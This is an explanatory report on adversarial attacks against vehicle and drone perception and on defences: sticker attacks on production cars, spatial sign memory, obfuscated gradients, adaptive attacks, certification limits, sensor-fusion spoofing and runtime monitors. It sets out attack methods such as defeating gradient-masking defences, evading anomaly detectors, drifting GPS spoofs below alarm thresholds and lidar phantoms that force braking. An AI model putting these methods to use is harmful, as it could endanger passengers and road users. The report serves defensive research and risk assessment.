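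The team also tested a published attack that uses a T-shirt with an adversarial pattern to hide pedestrians. The original version led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs, and the redesign raised this to 82%. So the finding that earlier attacks have no effect on the whole system applies to stop signs under one set of settings, not to hiding attacks in general.

All of these results come from simulations in which the attacker had complete knowledge of the detector, so they do not establish how a car on sale would behave. They show how the rest of a driving system can cancel an attack, and how an attacker who understands that system can make the attack work again.

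### Four production cars on a rooftop

In the later study, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which appeared at a security conference in February 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four real car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They agreed with the manufacturers not to identify the cars, and say only that the four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Car 1 recognises stop signs, Cars 3 and 4 recognise speed limit signs, and Car 2 recognises both.

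The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they used transfer attacks. They chose the three published hiding attacks that had already worked outdoors on unseen models: RP2, FTE, and a 2019 attack called SIB. None had public code, so they rebuilt all three with advice from the original authors. They designed each attack against two substitute detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. With five pairs of car and sign, this gave 30 combinations.

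They put the signs on the empty roof of a car park on sunny afternoons and drove each car past them three times per combination. An attack succeeded if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or at the moment of passing a speed limit sign. The timing differs because these cars display a new speed limit only once it applies. Every car displayed every unaltered sign.

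| Attack | Success on unseen models in the original paper | Combinations that fooled a production car |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% | 2 of 30 |

The overall success rate was 6.67%, about an eighth of what the original papers reported. Both successful attacks involved the stop sign and Car 2, and worked in all three runs. The same car read every altered speed limit sign correctly.

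The published rates did not predict which attack would work. FTE had transferred best by far, and had worked on one unnamed production car in its own paper, but it failed in every test here. RP2 had the lowest published rate, yet it hid the stop sign from Car 2 in every run when the researchers designed it against Faster R-CNN.

Three runs per combination are too few to show much about any single attack. An attack that worked 63% of the time would still fail three times in a row in about 5% of cases, so three failures rule out only higher success rates. Wang, Xie and colleagues answer that the car has many chances to detect the sign on each approach, and that results which never varied were unlikely to change with a few more runs. Thirty runs per combination would have taken at least ten hours per car, and the light would have changed completely in that time.

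The researchers drove at only 5 mph, the speed limit on the roof, and tested in one place and one kind of weather. They measured what the display showed, not whether a car braked or accelerated. They estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is optimistic because it counts all sales of the five candidate brands, including the one they did not test, and assumes that one model represents its whole brand.

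### Cars that remember signs

While investigating the low success rate, the researchers discovered that some of the cars stored signs by location. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Cars 2, 3 and 4 behaved every time as if the sign were still there, and discarded it only after passing its position. Car 1 did not retain the sign. Object trackers, by comparison, usually keep a lost object for three seconds at most.

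Wang, Xie and colleagues call this spatial memorization. It makes hiding a sign much harder, because the attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect and store the sign, but it makes faking a sign easier, because a single false detection is enough.

Suppose a car has ten separate chances to detect a sign, and the outcomes are independent. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each chance succeeds overall with probability

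0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

An appearing attack that works only 10% of the time at each chance succeeds with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

The weak appearing attack does almost twice as well as the strong hiding attack.

The study turns this into two measures that other researchers can calculate without a car. Divide the distance *d* at which the car normally detects a sign into *n* equal stretches, and let *h*ᵢ be the share of frames in stretch *i* in which the attack hides the sign. If the car moves at speed *v* and needs time *t* to store a detection, it has *d*/(*vt*) chances in total and *d*/(*nvt*) in each stretch. The system-level rate for hiding is then

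SysHA = product over all stretches of *h*ᵢ^(*d*/(*nvt*))

For an appearing attack that produces a false sign in a share *a*ᵢ of frames, it is

SysAA = 1 − product over all stretches of (1 − *a*ᵢ)^(*d*/(*nvt*))

An attack that always fails in the first of two equal stretches and always succeeds in the second scores 50% when averaged over frames. If the car remembers signs, a hiding attack with this pattern never works, because the car stores the sign in the first stretch, but an appearing attack always works.

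Wang, Xie and colleagues recalculated published attacks this way, averaging over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of up to a second:

| Hiding attack | White-box, frames hidden | White-box, SysHA | Transfer, frames hidden | Transfer, SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The transfer columns average the results on six other detectors. Measured by the share of frames in which the detector was fooled, SIB's hiding attack looked stronger than the appearing attack from the same 2019 paper. On the new measures, the appearing attack succeeds 64.2% of the time on unseen detectors, compared with 12.4% for hiding. Some refinements also add little on the new measures. Nesting a small sign inside a larger one, a pattern designed to work both near and far, increased the share of frames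 fooled by 22 percentage points but raised SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%.

These figures assume the chances are independent. But a pattern that fools a network in one frame is likely to fool it in the next, because the images are almost the same. If the ten chances in the example always had the same outcome, hiding would succeed 90% of the time and appearing 10%. Real cars probably fall between these two extremes, so SysHA is likely to underestimate hiding attacks and SysAA to overestimate appearing ones.

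SysHA also counts the last few metres before the sign, where a detection still defeats an attack on the display but comes too late for a car that has to stop. So the score is a poor predictor of whether a self-driving car would run the sign.

The formula also suggests that the rooftop test was unusually hard for the attacker. With a detection distance of 50 metres and a storage time of one second, a car at 5 mph has about 22 chances to detect the sign, and a car at 30 mph has fewer than 4. An attack with a 90% probability of hiding the sign at each chance would succeed in about 9% of approaches at 5 mph and 68% at 30 mph.

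Memory can't be the whole explanation for the low success rate either. Every attack on Car 1 failed even though it has no memory, and the only car that was fooled, Car 2, does remember signs. Wang, Xie and colleagues call memory one potential major factor and say they don't know why Car 2 was fooled. They can rule out stored maps as the reason the other attacks failed, because the team had just put the signs up on a roof and no map contained them.

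### Following an error through the vehicle

Stop signs are a simple case, because the car either stops or doesn't. Zhang, Luo and colleagues looked for general conditions under which a false sensor reading affects the brakes or steering. They reviewed 121 papers on attacks and defences for cars, ground robots and drones, and represented the attacks as System Error Propagation Graphs.

Such a graph starts with a physical attack, such as laser pulses fired at a lidar, and ends with a physical consequence, such as hard braking. Between them are errors in the vehicle's components. Arrows connect an error to those it can cause, and each arrow carries a condition, for example that the lidar outweighs the camera in sensor fusion. Three properties of an error largely decide how far it travels:

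- Precision is how exactly the attacker controls the error. Weather, aiming and ignorance of the vehicle's software all reduce it.
- Continuity is how reliably the error persists from frame to frame. An attack that works in fewer than 90% of frames can rate no higher than "medium".
- Distance is how close the false or missing object is to the vehicle. Hard braking and collisions require an error close by.

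An attacker can use a laser to make a lidar detect a phantom car. The most direct way to force hard braking is to place the phantom right in front of the victim, but it is difficult to create one within 5 metres of a modern lidar. The attacker can instead create a moving phantom at medium distance. The tracker follows it, the prediction software extends its path until it crosses the victim's, and the planner brakes to avoid the predicted collision. This method doesn't need a close phantom, but the phantom has to move plausibly over many frames.

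When an error affects planning only indirectly, as a misread sign does, the outcome also depends on what else is on the road. For example, hiding a stop sign won't cause a crash at an empty junction.

Researchers have examined sensor fusion less than any other condition. Zhang, Luo and colleagues found that only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation had been tested on a system that combined sensors. The published success rates of the other 55 don't show whether they would work on such a system.

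Real driving software also contains conditions that a simplified test leaves out. Apollo runs its movement-prediction network only when another vehicle is close and the road has no clear lane markings, and it may make no prediction for an object that is barely moving. One published attack places objects around a parked car so that the prediction network forecasts that the car will pull out, but Apollo would not have made that forecast.

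The graphs can also help attackers, because they show which routes nobody has used. The survey lists 12 such routes and tests three of them on recorded drives. In one test, changing a nearby vehicle's label from "car" to "motorcycle" for half a second made the tracker drop the car and start a new track for a motorcycle. The new track was too short for any prediction, so the system briefly had no forecast for a vehicle right beside it. Causing a wrong label for half a second may be easier for an attacker than hiding the vehicle completely.

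The method gives no probabilities. Two experts built each graph by hand and settled their differences by discussion. Of 15 specialists who reviewed graphs of papers they knew well, nearly all thought the routes were correct, but only 53% were satisfied with how the graphs represented uncertainty. The survey also leaves out end-to-end systems.

### Low averages and accidental protection

The studies show that many papers overstated what their attacks would do to a vehicle. These papers averaged over frames even though the car needs only some of them, and sometimes counted misses that would have happened without the attack. The fall from 51.6% to 6.67% on production cars is strong evidence that published transfer rates do not carry over to such cars, although the slow speed on the roof probably exaggerates the drop.

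A manufacturer should still not treat 6.67% as its risk, because that figure is an average over cars, signs and attacks, and an attacker can choose the combination most likely to work. Someone who wanted Car 2 to miss a stop sign could hire one, try the six altered signs in a quiet car park and use either of the two that worked every time. The relevant figure for that car and sign is the best attack's success rate, which was 100% in the test. The researchers left SysAdv out of the rooftop test because nobody had shown that it transfers to unseen models, so it is still unknown how production cars respond to attacks designed for the whole system.

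The protection the studies found was also mostly accidental. The cars' memory for signs makes sense as a way to keep the right sign on the display for as long as the driver needs it, and nothing in the study suggests that anyone added it to resist attacks. In the simulator, the outcome depended on how hard the car would brake, which an engineer might set for comfort. A later update could shorten the memory or soften the braking for good reasons and remove the protection, and an ordinary test with unaltered signs would not reveal the loss. Car 1, a recent production model, has no such memory.

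Updates can also remove weaknesses, as the newer Mobileye camera did in McAfee's tests. But a manufacturer that doesn't know why its car resisted an attack can't predict whether the next update will make the car more or less resistant. It also can't simply keep the memory as a defence, because the same memory could make the car keep obeying a sign projected for only one second until it has driven past.

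## Which defences hold against an attacker who knows them?

The memory for signs protected some production cars by accident. Researchers judge deliberate defences by adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with full knowledge of the defence. Cryptographers have also assumed since the nineteenth century that the attacker knows how a cipher works, because an enemy may capture a cipher machine or bribe someone who built it.

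Defending is harder than attacking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that one working attack is enough to show that a defence fails, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

### Hiding the gradient

Many early defences stopped the gradient attacks of the time without making the network more reliable. Suppose a car rounds every pixel's brightness to the nearest multiple of 32 before passing the image to its network, to remove small changes. A pixel that rises from 100 to 101 still rounds to 96, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent (PGD) has no direction to follow. But when a pixel rises from 111 to 113, its rounded value jumps from 96 to 128, so a small change can still alter what the network receives. Adversarial images therefore still exist, although the attacker can no longer find them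 in the usual way.

Athalye and colleagues named this effect "obfuscated gradients". They examined nine defences from a 2018 machine learning conference whose designers claimed, without proof, that the defences resisted white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers found a way around each cause of these gradients.

Some defences cleaned up the image with a step that has no useful slope, like the rounding above. If *g* is the clean-up step and *f* is the network, the attacker runs both as normal but computes the gradient as if *g* had left the image unchanged:

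gradient of *f*(*g*(*x*)) ≈ gradient of *f*, measured at *g*(*x*)

An attacker can usually get past a clean-up step by computing the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged. This works because the step has to return an image close to the original, or the network would do badly on ordinary photographs. Other defences changed the image at random each time, so the gradient from any single run was misleading. The attacker can average the gradient over many runs, as in Expectation over Transformation. A few defences passed the image through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient became almost zero or far too large to use. The attacker can then search only among images that the chain would leave unchanged, which removes the need for a gradient through it.

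Under these attacks, the accuracy of six of the seven defences fell to between 0% and 9%. The seventh kept 55%, on handwritten digits.

The same paper lists five warning signs of obfuscated gradients. One is a black-box attack that does better than a white-box one, and another is an attack that sometimes fails even when it may change the image without limit. Researchers began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected that the signs don't cover every case, as Athalye and colleagues had warned.

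### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report that almost no new defences in 2017 were tested against an adaptive attack before publication, but a third were in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020. The team still broke all thirteen recent defences it chose from leading conferences, and found that most added no robustness. The designers of twelve defences accepted the results, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

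The designers had often tested their defences with an attack that broke some earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient at any one point is useless to an attacker. The attacker can instead estimate the overall slope from the network's outputs, as in a black-box attack.

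Several other defences were designed to detect adversarial images by the unusual values they produce inside the network. To evade such a detector, an attacker can take an ordinary photograph of a speed limit sign, record the values it produces at some layer of the network, and alter a picture of a stop sign until it produces nearly the same values. The altered picture then has no unusual values for the detector to find.

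Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they chose, without needing new techniques. They reported on every defence they had chosen, whatever the outcome, but they picked defences that illustrated different ideas, so their result doesn't estimate how many published defences fail. They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because an attacker must tailor each one to the defence.

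Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr (2025) write in *Position* that resistance to small pixel changes remains largely unsolved after a decade and that many evaluations still lack rigour. They support the second claim with studies from 2017 to 2020, so it is an informed judgement rather than a new measurement.

Rando and colleagues are mainly concerned about language models, which they think are even harder to defend and to test. A researcher can limit a pixel attack to changes of, say, 8/255 and test a defence within that limit. Nobody has a comparable limit for what a stranger may write on a sign, which is a problem for vehicles that read signs the way the models in the CHAI experiments did. The strongest attacks on language models also tend to come from people rather than optimisation, so a developer can't find the worst case by running a standard program. Rando and colleagues see little improvement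 against the best attacks, though they accept that typical attacks may have become harder, as researchers who consider newer models clearly more robust argue.

### Training on attacks

One of the nine defences from 2018 held up well. Adversarial training changes what the network learns from, and its aim is to find the parameters *θ* that minimise the loss under attack:

minimise over *θ*: E [ max *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ], with the maximum over every *δ* in *Δ*

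For each batch of training images, the software first works on the attacker's inner problem, running PGD to find harmful changes within the limit. It then works on the engineer's outer problem, adjusting the parameters so that the network classifies the altered images correctly. For the next batch, it runs new attacks against the updated network. If PGD takes ten steps, each batch needs eleven gradient computations instead of one, so training takes roughly eleven times as long.

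Adversarial training doesn't hide the gradient. When Athalye and colleagues attacked a network trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, it still classified 47% of the images correctly, about what the method's designers had claimed.

Researchers compare such networks on *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), a public leaderboard that tests each one with AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the leaderboard's results with those of ordinary networks. The table shows the most robust network for each collection of photographs. The last column shows the best ordinary network, which may have a different design from the robust one.

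| Photographs | Largest change per value | Normal accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary network, normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

The rise from 47% to 75% on CIFAR-10 is real progress, but the attacker can still fool the best network on about one in five of the photographs it would otherwise classify correctly. The leaderboard also has no network newer than 2024.

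Part of the gap in normal accuracy between robust and ordinary networks comes from differences in their design. When Bunzel compared all 30 robust ImageNet networks with ordinary ones of the same or a closely related design, the robust networks were still 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average. Work by Ilyas and colleagues suggests that this is because adversarial training discourages a network from using fragile features that help on ordinary photographs. Researchers disagree about whether better training could remove this loss of accuracy. A car with a robust network would make more mistakes in normal driving and fewer under attack, so a manufacturer that expects few attacks may reasonably decide not to use one.

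All three networks in the table add MeanSparse to adversarial training. MeanSparse replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself, which removes small variations that an attacker might exploit. This also flattens the gradient over that range, so the method deserves the same suspicion as the rounding example. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, tested a smaller network against an adaptive attack designed with full knowledge of where these replacements happen. The attack lowered accuracy further than plain PGD, but the network still did better than one without MeanSparse. Tests like this, by a defence's own designers, proved insufficient thirteen times in 2020. The 75.28% is therefore best read as an upper limit that a better attack could lower, and the leaderboard's organisers invite outsiders to try.

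An attacker can also use changes outside the set *Δ*. For example, a network trained on faint changes to every pixel has not been trained on a sticker that completely changes a few of them. Meyers (2025) reports more generally in his doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, that common measures of robustness are poor indicators of how models perform under real attacks.

### A proof for small changes

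Certified robustness is a proof that no change to an input within a stated limit can alter the model's answer, so no new attack could defeat the defence within that limit. Randomised smoothing is the technique most often used for large networks, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a tight guarantee for it in 2019.

The car makes many copies of the image, adds independent random noise to every value in each copy, and takes the network's most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. If the network returns the top class for a share *p*₁ of all possible noisy copies and the runner-up for a share *p*₂, the answer can't change within a radius of

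*R* = (*σ* / 2) × [ Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂) ]

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326, because 99% of a normal distribution lies below the point 2.326 standard deviations above its average. Suppose *σ* is 0.5 and *p*₁ is 0.99. The runner-up has at most the remaining 0.01, and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326, so

*R* = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16

The radius is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values in the image.

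The proof considers the worst network that could have produced the same shares. Moving the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. The share of correct answers falls fastest if all the wrong ones lie beyond a flat boundary and the attacker moves straight towards it. After a move of length *r*, the share is still at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − *r* / *σ* )

where Φ converts a position back into a share. A move of 0.5 leaves at least 91% of the copies correct. At 1.16 the guaranteed share is down to 50%, and the proof ends there.

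Nobody can calculate *p*₁ exactly for a large network, so the software estimates it from a sample. If the network labels all of 300 noisy copies "stop sign", the rule of three gives 95% confidence that *p*₁ is at least 0.99. At ten images a second, the network has to run 3,000 times a second. Even 100,000 copies, all labelled "stop sign", would raise the radius only to about 2. The network also has to recognise signs through heavy noise, which lowers its accuracy.

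### Why the radius does not cover a sticker

A radius of 1.16 is smaller than it may seem. Changing each of the 150,528 values in an image of 224 by 224 pixels by only 1/255 gives a distance of

√150,528 × 1/255 ≈ 1.52

which is already outside the radius. So is changing a single pixel from black to white, since its three colour values each change by 1 and the distance is √3, or 1.73.

Suppose a sticker covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each of their 1,200 colour values by 0.5. The distance between the altered image and the original is then √1,200 × 0.5, or 17.3, about 15 times the radius. To extend the radius that far with the same *p*₁, the noise would need a standard deviation of 7.4, more than seven times the range from black to white, and the sign would be unrecognisable.

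An attacker who can't break the proof can make changes larger than it covers. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, gives the example of the Shadow Attack, which makes smooth changes that are large in Euclidean distance but look natural to people. The network then returns a wrong answer, and the smoothing procedure issues a certificate for it. The theorem still holds, because it guarantees only that nearby images get the same answer. The certificate therefore gives the car no way to check whether that answer is right.

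A patch certificate uses a different limit. The attacker may change pixels as much as they like, but only within one region of a stated size. In one method, which Levine and Feizi published in 2020, the network classifies many narrow vertical strips of the image separately, and the strips then vote. Suppose there are 224 overlapping strips, each 19 pixels wide and starting one pixel after the last. A patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most

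32 + 19 − 1 = 50

of them. At worst, the attacker turns all 50 from "stop sign" to "speed limit", which takes 50 votes from one and gives them to the other. If "stop sign" led by more than 100 votes, it still wins, whatever the patch looks like. With 170 votes against 54, for example, the attacker could only bring the result to 120 against 104.

The most obvious attack is to use a wider sticker, or several separate ones like those of Eykholt and colleagues, which could affect more strips than the certificate allows. A sticker also takes up more pixels as the car approaches. One that is 10 pixels wide at 40 metres is 40 pixels wide at 10 metres, so a certificate for 32 pixels would no longer hold. If the software crops and resizes the sign first, the sticker stays the same size relative to the image, but it may cover so much of the sign that too few strips are left to outvote it. The certificate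 doesn't cover infrared light or blur that affects the whole image.

### More sensors, and their assumptions

The remaining defences accept that a network will sometimes be wrong and try to keep the vehicle safe anyway. The most common is sensor fusion, which assumes that at least one sensor is correct and that the software gives that sensor enough weight. An attacker can break either assumption. An object can be shaped so that both camera and lidar miss it, so neither sensor is correct. Spoofed lidar points that line up with a real car in the camera image can make the software give the camera too little weight.

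The weight a car gives each sensor can change from moment to moment. The survey by Zhang, Luo and colleagues describes an attack on cars that combine satellite navigation with lidar and an inertial unit. The attacker waits until the other sources are uncertain enough for the satellite signal to override them, then spoofs that signal and sends the car off the road.

Fusion also requires that the sensors describe the same instant. Some attacks delay one sensor's data by overloading the software that processes it. Zhang, Luo and colleagues simulated such a delay by shifting the lidar data by one second in recordings of real drives. A widely used fusion network then put objects in the wrong place and missed a vehicle only 10 metres ahead. The test shows how sensitive the network is to a delay, not how easily an attacker could cause one on the road.

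Drones can carry several sensors of the same kind. Pixhawk, a family of flight controllers, combines inertial units that resonate at different frequencies, so a single tone should not disturb all of them. An attacker would have to play several tones at once or use electromagnetic interference, which doesn't depend on those frequencies.

### Checking whether the measurements fit together

A consistency check compares measurements that ought to agree. A real van blocks laser pulses, so the lidar should record nothing directly behind it. A van also can't appear out of nowhere or jump five metres sideways between two frames. Zhang, Luo and colleagues explain that such checks work because most attackers can't control an error precisely or sustain it in every frame. They expect the checks to be most useful outdoors, where there are many features to compare.

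An adaptive attacker creates a false scene that obeys the rules the defence checks. The phantom car in a mirror should pass the checks above, because real laser pulses have hit a real car and nothing behind the phantom returns an echo. A brightness check has a better chance of catching it. In an attack called SLAP, the attacker projects a pattern onto a sign in short bursts to get past software that looks for anomalies.

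Slow attacks can defeat checks for sudden jumps. Suppose localisation software predicts the car's position and raises an alarm if a satellite fix differs from the prediction by more than 0.5 metres. Otherwise, it moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the fix. An attacker who keeps each false fix just under 0.5 metres from the prediction never sets off the alarm, and each fix moves the estimate by

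0.1 × 0.5 m = 5 cm

At ten fixes a second, the position estimate is 0.75 metres off after 1.5 seconds, enough to put a car on a motorway lane line. Each new prediction starts from an estimate that the attacker has already moved, so it stays close to the attacker's next false fix. But the attacker must follow the car closely enough to know roughly what position it will predict.

A designer can lower the threshold or add up small differences over time, but ordinary noise will then cause more false alarms. If a check runs ten times a second and gives one false alarm per million checks, a car will have a false alarm about every 28 hours of driving, and a fleet of 4,000 cars driving at once will have about 144 an hour.

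A defence that checks measurements against each other can miss an error that shifts them all equally. Zhang, Luo and colleagues shifted a car's estimate of its own position by less than a metre, which made all the vehicles around it appear to shift by the same amount. The prediction software then forecast that one of them would accelerate towards the car. A check that only compared the vehicles' positions with each other would have found nothing wrong, because their relative positions were still correct.

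### A simple controller in reserve

A runtime monitor checks a learned component during operation and can override it. In the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, the monitor switches between an advanced controller that performs better but can't be proven safe and one simple enough for engineers to verify. The monitor leaves the advanced controller in charge as long as the simple one could still recover the system from any state it might be in at the next check. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used control laws from the older 747.

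Consider a car with a stationary obstacle *d* metres ahead. The simple controller does nothing but brake. The monitor checks every *T* seconds, and in the worst case the network accelerates as hard as it can until the next check. If *v* is the speed, *a* the greatest acceleration and *b* the braking rate, the monitor has to take over when

*d* ≤ *vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)² / (2*b*)

The first two terms are the distance covered before the next check, and the last is the braking distance. At 50 km/h, with a check every 0.1 seconds, acceleration of 3 m/s² and braking of 8 m/s², the total is 14 metres. The car stops before it hits the obstacle whatever the network outputs, and this can be proved with school physics.

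But the proof assumes that *d* is correct. If the monitor gets the distance from the same lidar as the network, an attacker who removes the obstacle from the lidar data hides it from both. The proofs about ACAS Xu have the same limit, and so does Interfuser's safety controller, which relies on a map of objects that the attacked network produces.

The monitor is much harder to fool if it has its own sensor, such as a radar. Attackers can spoof radar too, by adding false objects or drowning out real ones, but they would then have to deceive two different systems at once. Zhang, Luo and colleagues add that defences in the control software work mainly against large or lasting errors, so a monitor may miss an attack that moves the car only slightly.

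With Simplex, the car's safety depends on a distance measurement, a few lines of arithmetic and the brakes, and engineers can examine each of these separately. Simplex therefore deserves more confidence than another filter in front of the network, which would leave the car's safety dependent on the network's unpredictable responses to strange inputs.

### When stopping is what the attacker wants

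A monitor also gives the attacker a new target. Anyone who can make it take over can make the car brake at will, and several of the defences above also stop the car when something looks wrong. An attacker could use these responses to block a street, trap a passenger or cause a rear-end collision.

The designer can't avoid this by choosing a better threshold. Let *p* be the probability that an obstacle is real. If hitting it would do harm *H* and braking for nothing would do harm *B*, the car should brake when

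*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, or *p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

If hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times worse than a needless stop, the car should brake whenever it estimates the probability of a pedestrian ahead at more than about 0.1%. An attacker can then stop the car with a very unconvincing phantom pedestrian. If the designer raises the threshold to 50%, the phantom has to be convincing, but an attacker can then cause a death by lowering the car's confidence in a real pedestrian to 40%.

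Some attackers need no false sensor data. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe researchers who searched for places to put ordinary objects so that the planner becomes far too cautious and brakes or takes a detour. They also suggest an attack that nobody has yet tried, in which a series of different false objects would hold a car at a junction indefinitely.

A graded response makes both kinds of attack less rewarding. When the sensors disagree, the car can first slow from 50 to 30 km/h, which cuts its hard-braking distance from 12 metres to about 4. This gives it more time to look again from a different position, where a phantom that works only from one angle may disappear. If doubt remains, the car can pull over instead of stopping in its lane. Nearby cars could confirm whether the obstacle exists, but an attacker may forge their messages. A remote operator can look at the camera images and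 tell the car to drive on, unless the attacker has also jammed the radio link.

### When the vehicle cannot stop

An aeroplane's safe fallback depends on what it is doing. It can brake while rolling along the runway, but it cannot pull over in flight. If a runway camera and the radio landing aid disagree during an approach, the crew can climb away and try again, which does not require a precise position. An airliner's inertial navigation typically drifts by about a nautical mile an hour, or roughly 150 metres in five minutes. That is accurate enough for flying away from the airport, but not for finding a runway 45 metres wide.

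An attacker on the ground can repeat the interference when the aircraft next tries to land. Jets normally plan to land with at least 30 minutes of fuel in reserve, which covers two more approaches if each takes 15 minutes. Diverting early to another airport, out of the attacker's range, is usually better, so the crew has to decide while the aircraft still has enough fuel to get there.

When a collision warning might be fake, the crew may have no safe default. Ignoring an order to climb is dangerous if the other aircraft is real, but obeying it may take them towards a third aircraft.

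Small drones have more options, but each relies on a sensor that may be under attack. Returning to the launch point requires satellite navigation, and a spoofed drone will fly to the wrong place. Hovering requires working gyroscopes, which a loud tone can disturb. Landing at once requires clear ground below, and in the CHAI experiments a sign made a drone choose a crowded roof. A designer therefore needs several fallbacks and a rule for choosing one that doesn't use the sensor in doubt. An open parachute needs none of these sensors, but the drone comes down wherever the wind carries it.

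## Who would attack such systems, and how much should designers worry?

Defences cost money and can make a car's perception less accurate, so a manufacturer has to judge how likely an attack is. Sceptics consider it very unlikely. They argue that anyone who wants to make a car crash can do so without attacking its machine learning, that real attackers prefer simple methods, and that the recorded harm has come from ordinary failures.

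### Easier ways to cause a crash

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked at well over fifty papers on defences against small changes to an input, and asked whether a real attacker would bother with such changes. Their best-known example is the stop sign. Designing stickers that fool a network takes effort and expertise, and the stickers may not work on the car's software. An attacker could instead cover the sign with a picture of another sign, put a bag over it, or knock it over, which works in any light and from any angle. The same reasoning applies to dropping an object on the road or dazzling a driver.

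An attacker can knock a sign over, but so can the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that a manufacturer should want a network that resists invisible changes but recognises ordinary signs less well. They could not find a real product that an attacker could fool only by making an undetectable change.

They also reproduced a comparison in which one attack-resistant network was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. A similar calculation works for the ImageNet networks that Bunzel compared. Let *q* be the share of images that an attacker has altered. The robust network classifies 78.80% of ordinary images and 62.12% of altered ones correctly. The best ordinary network manages 91.00% of ordinary images and, let us assume, none of the altered ones. The robust network then makes fewer mistakes overall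 if

*q* × 62.12 > (1 − *q*) × 12.20, so *q* > 0.16

An attacker would have to alter about one image in six, which is implausible for road signs. But the calculation gives all mistakes equal weight, and an attacker chooses the dangerous ones. If a mistake on an altered image does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about one image in 5,000. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper but disagreed with part of it, thought it was usually too optimistic to assume there is never an attacker and too pessimistic to assume there always is one. He added that how often errors occur matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily and repeat them.

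The sceptics' argument is strongest when an attacker wants any car to crash at a junction, but knocking over a sign gives no control over where a car goes next. *Beyond Crash* (2026) studies attackers who want to hijack a vehicle rather than wreck it, although its physical tests used only a small model car.

### What real attackers do

The best evidence that attackers prefer simple methods comes from phishing, in which criminals copy a company's login page to steal passwords. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examines a commercial detector that uses image recognition to find such pages. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about 9,174 pages. The researchers went through 4,600 of them to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The criminals had restyled the company's name on 25 of these, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on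 20. The researchers concluded that the criminals had probably not calculated gradients to devise these tricks, but conceded that only the attackers could say for certain.

The sample was biased towards this conclusion because it included only pages the detector was uncertain about. A good gradient attack produces a page that the detector confidently classifies as harmless, so the sample would have missed it. Four years later, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cited a lack of concrete evidence that any real attacker had used gradients to evade a network intrusion detector.

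There is less evidence about attacks on vehicles. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022, and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". A short search of research papers and news reports up to December 2026 found no documented case of anyone maliciously using an adversarial example against a vehicle on a public road. That search did not cover incident databases or regulators' files, so it is weak evidence that no such attack has happened.

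Even if no attack had ever caused a driverless car to crash, such crashes could be more frequent than one might expect. Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million miles without a driver and add about 4 million a week, according to Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. If no attack had caused a crash over that distance, the rule of three would put the rate below one in 90 million miles, with 95% confidence. At the current mileage, a rate near that limit would still mean about one crash every five months. The rule also assumes that future attackers will be as rare as past ones, and a single well-publicised success could make them more common.

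### Cones, eggs and fire

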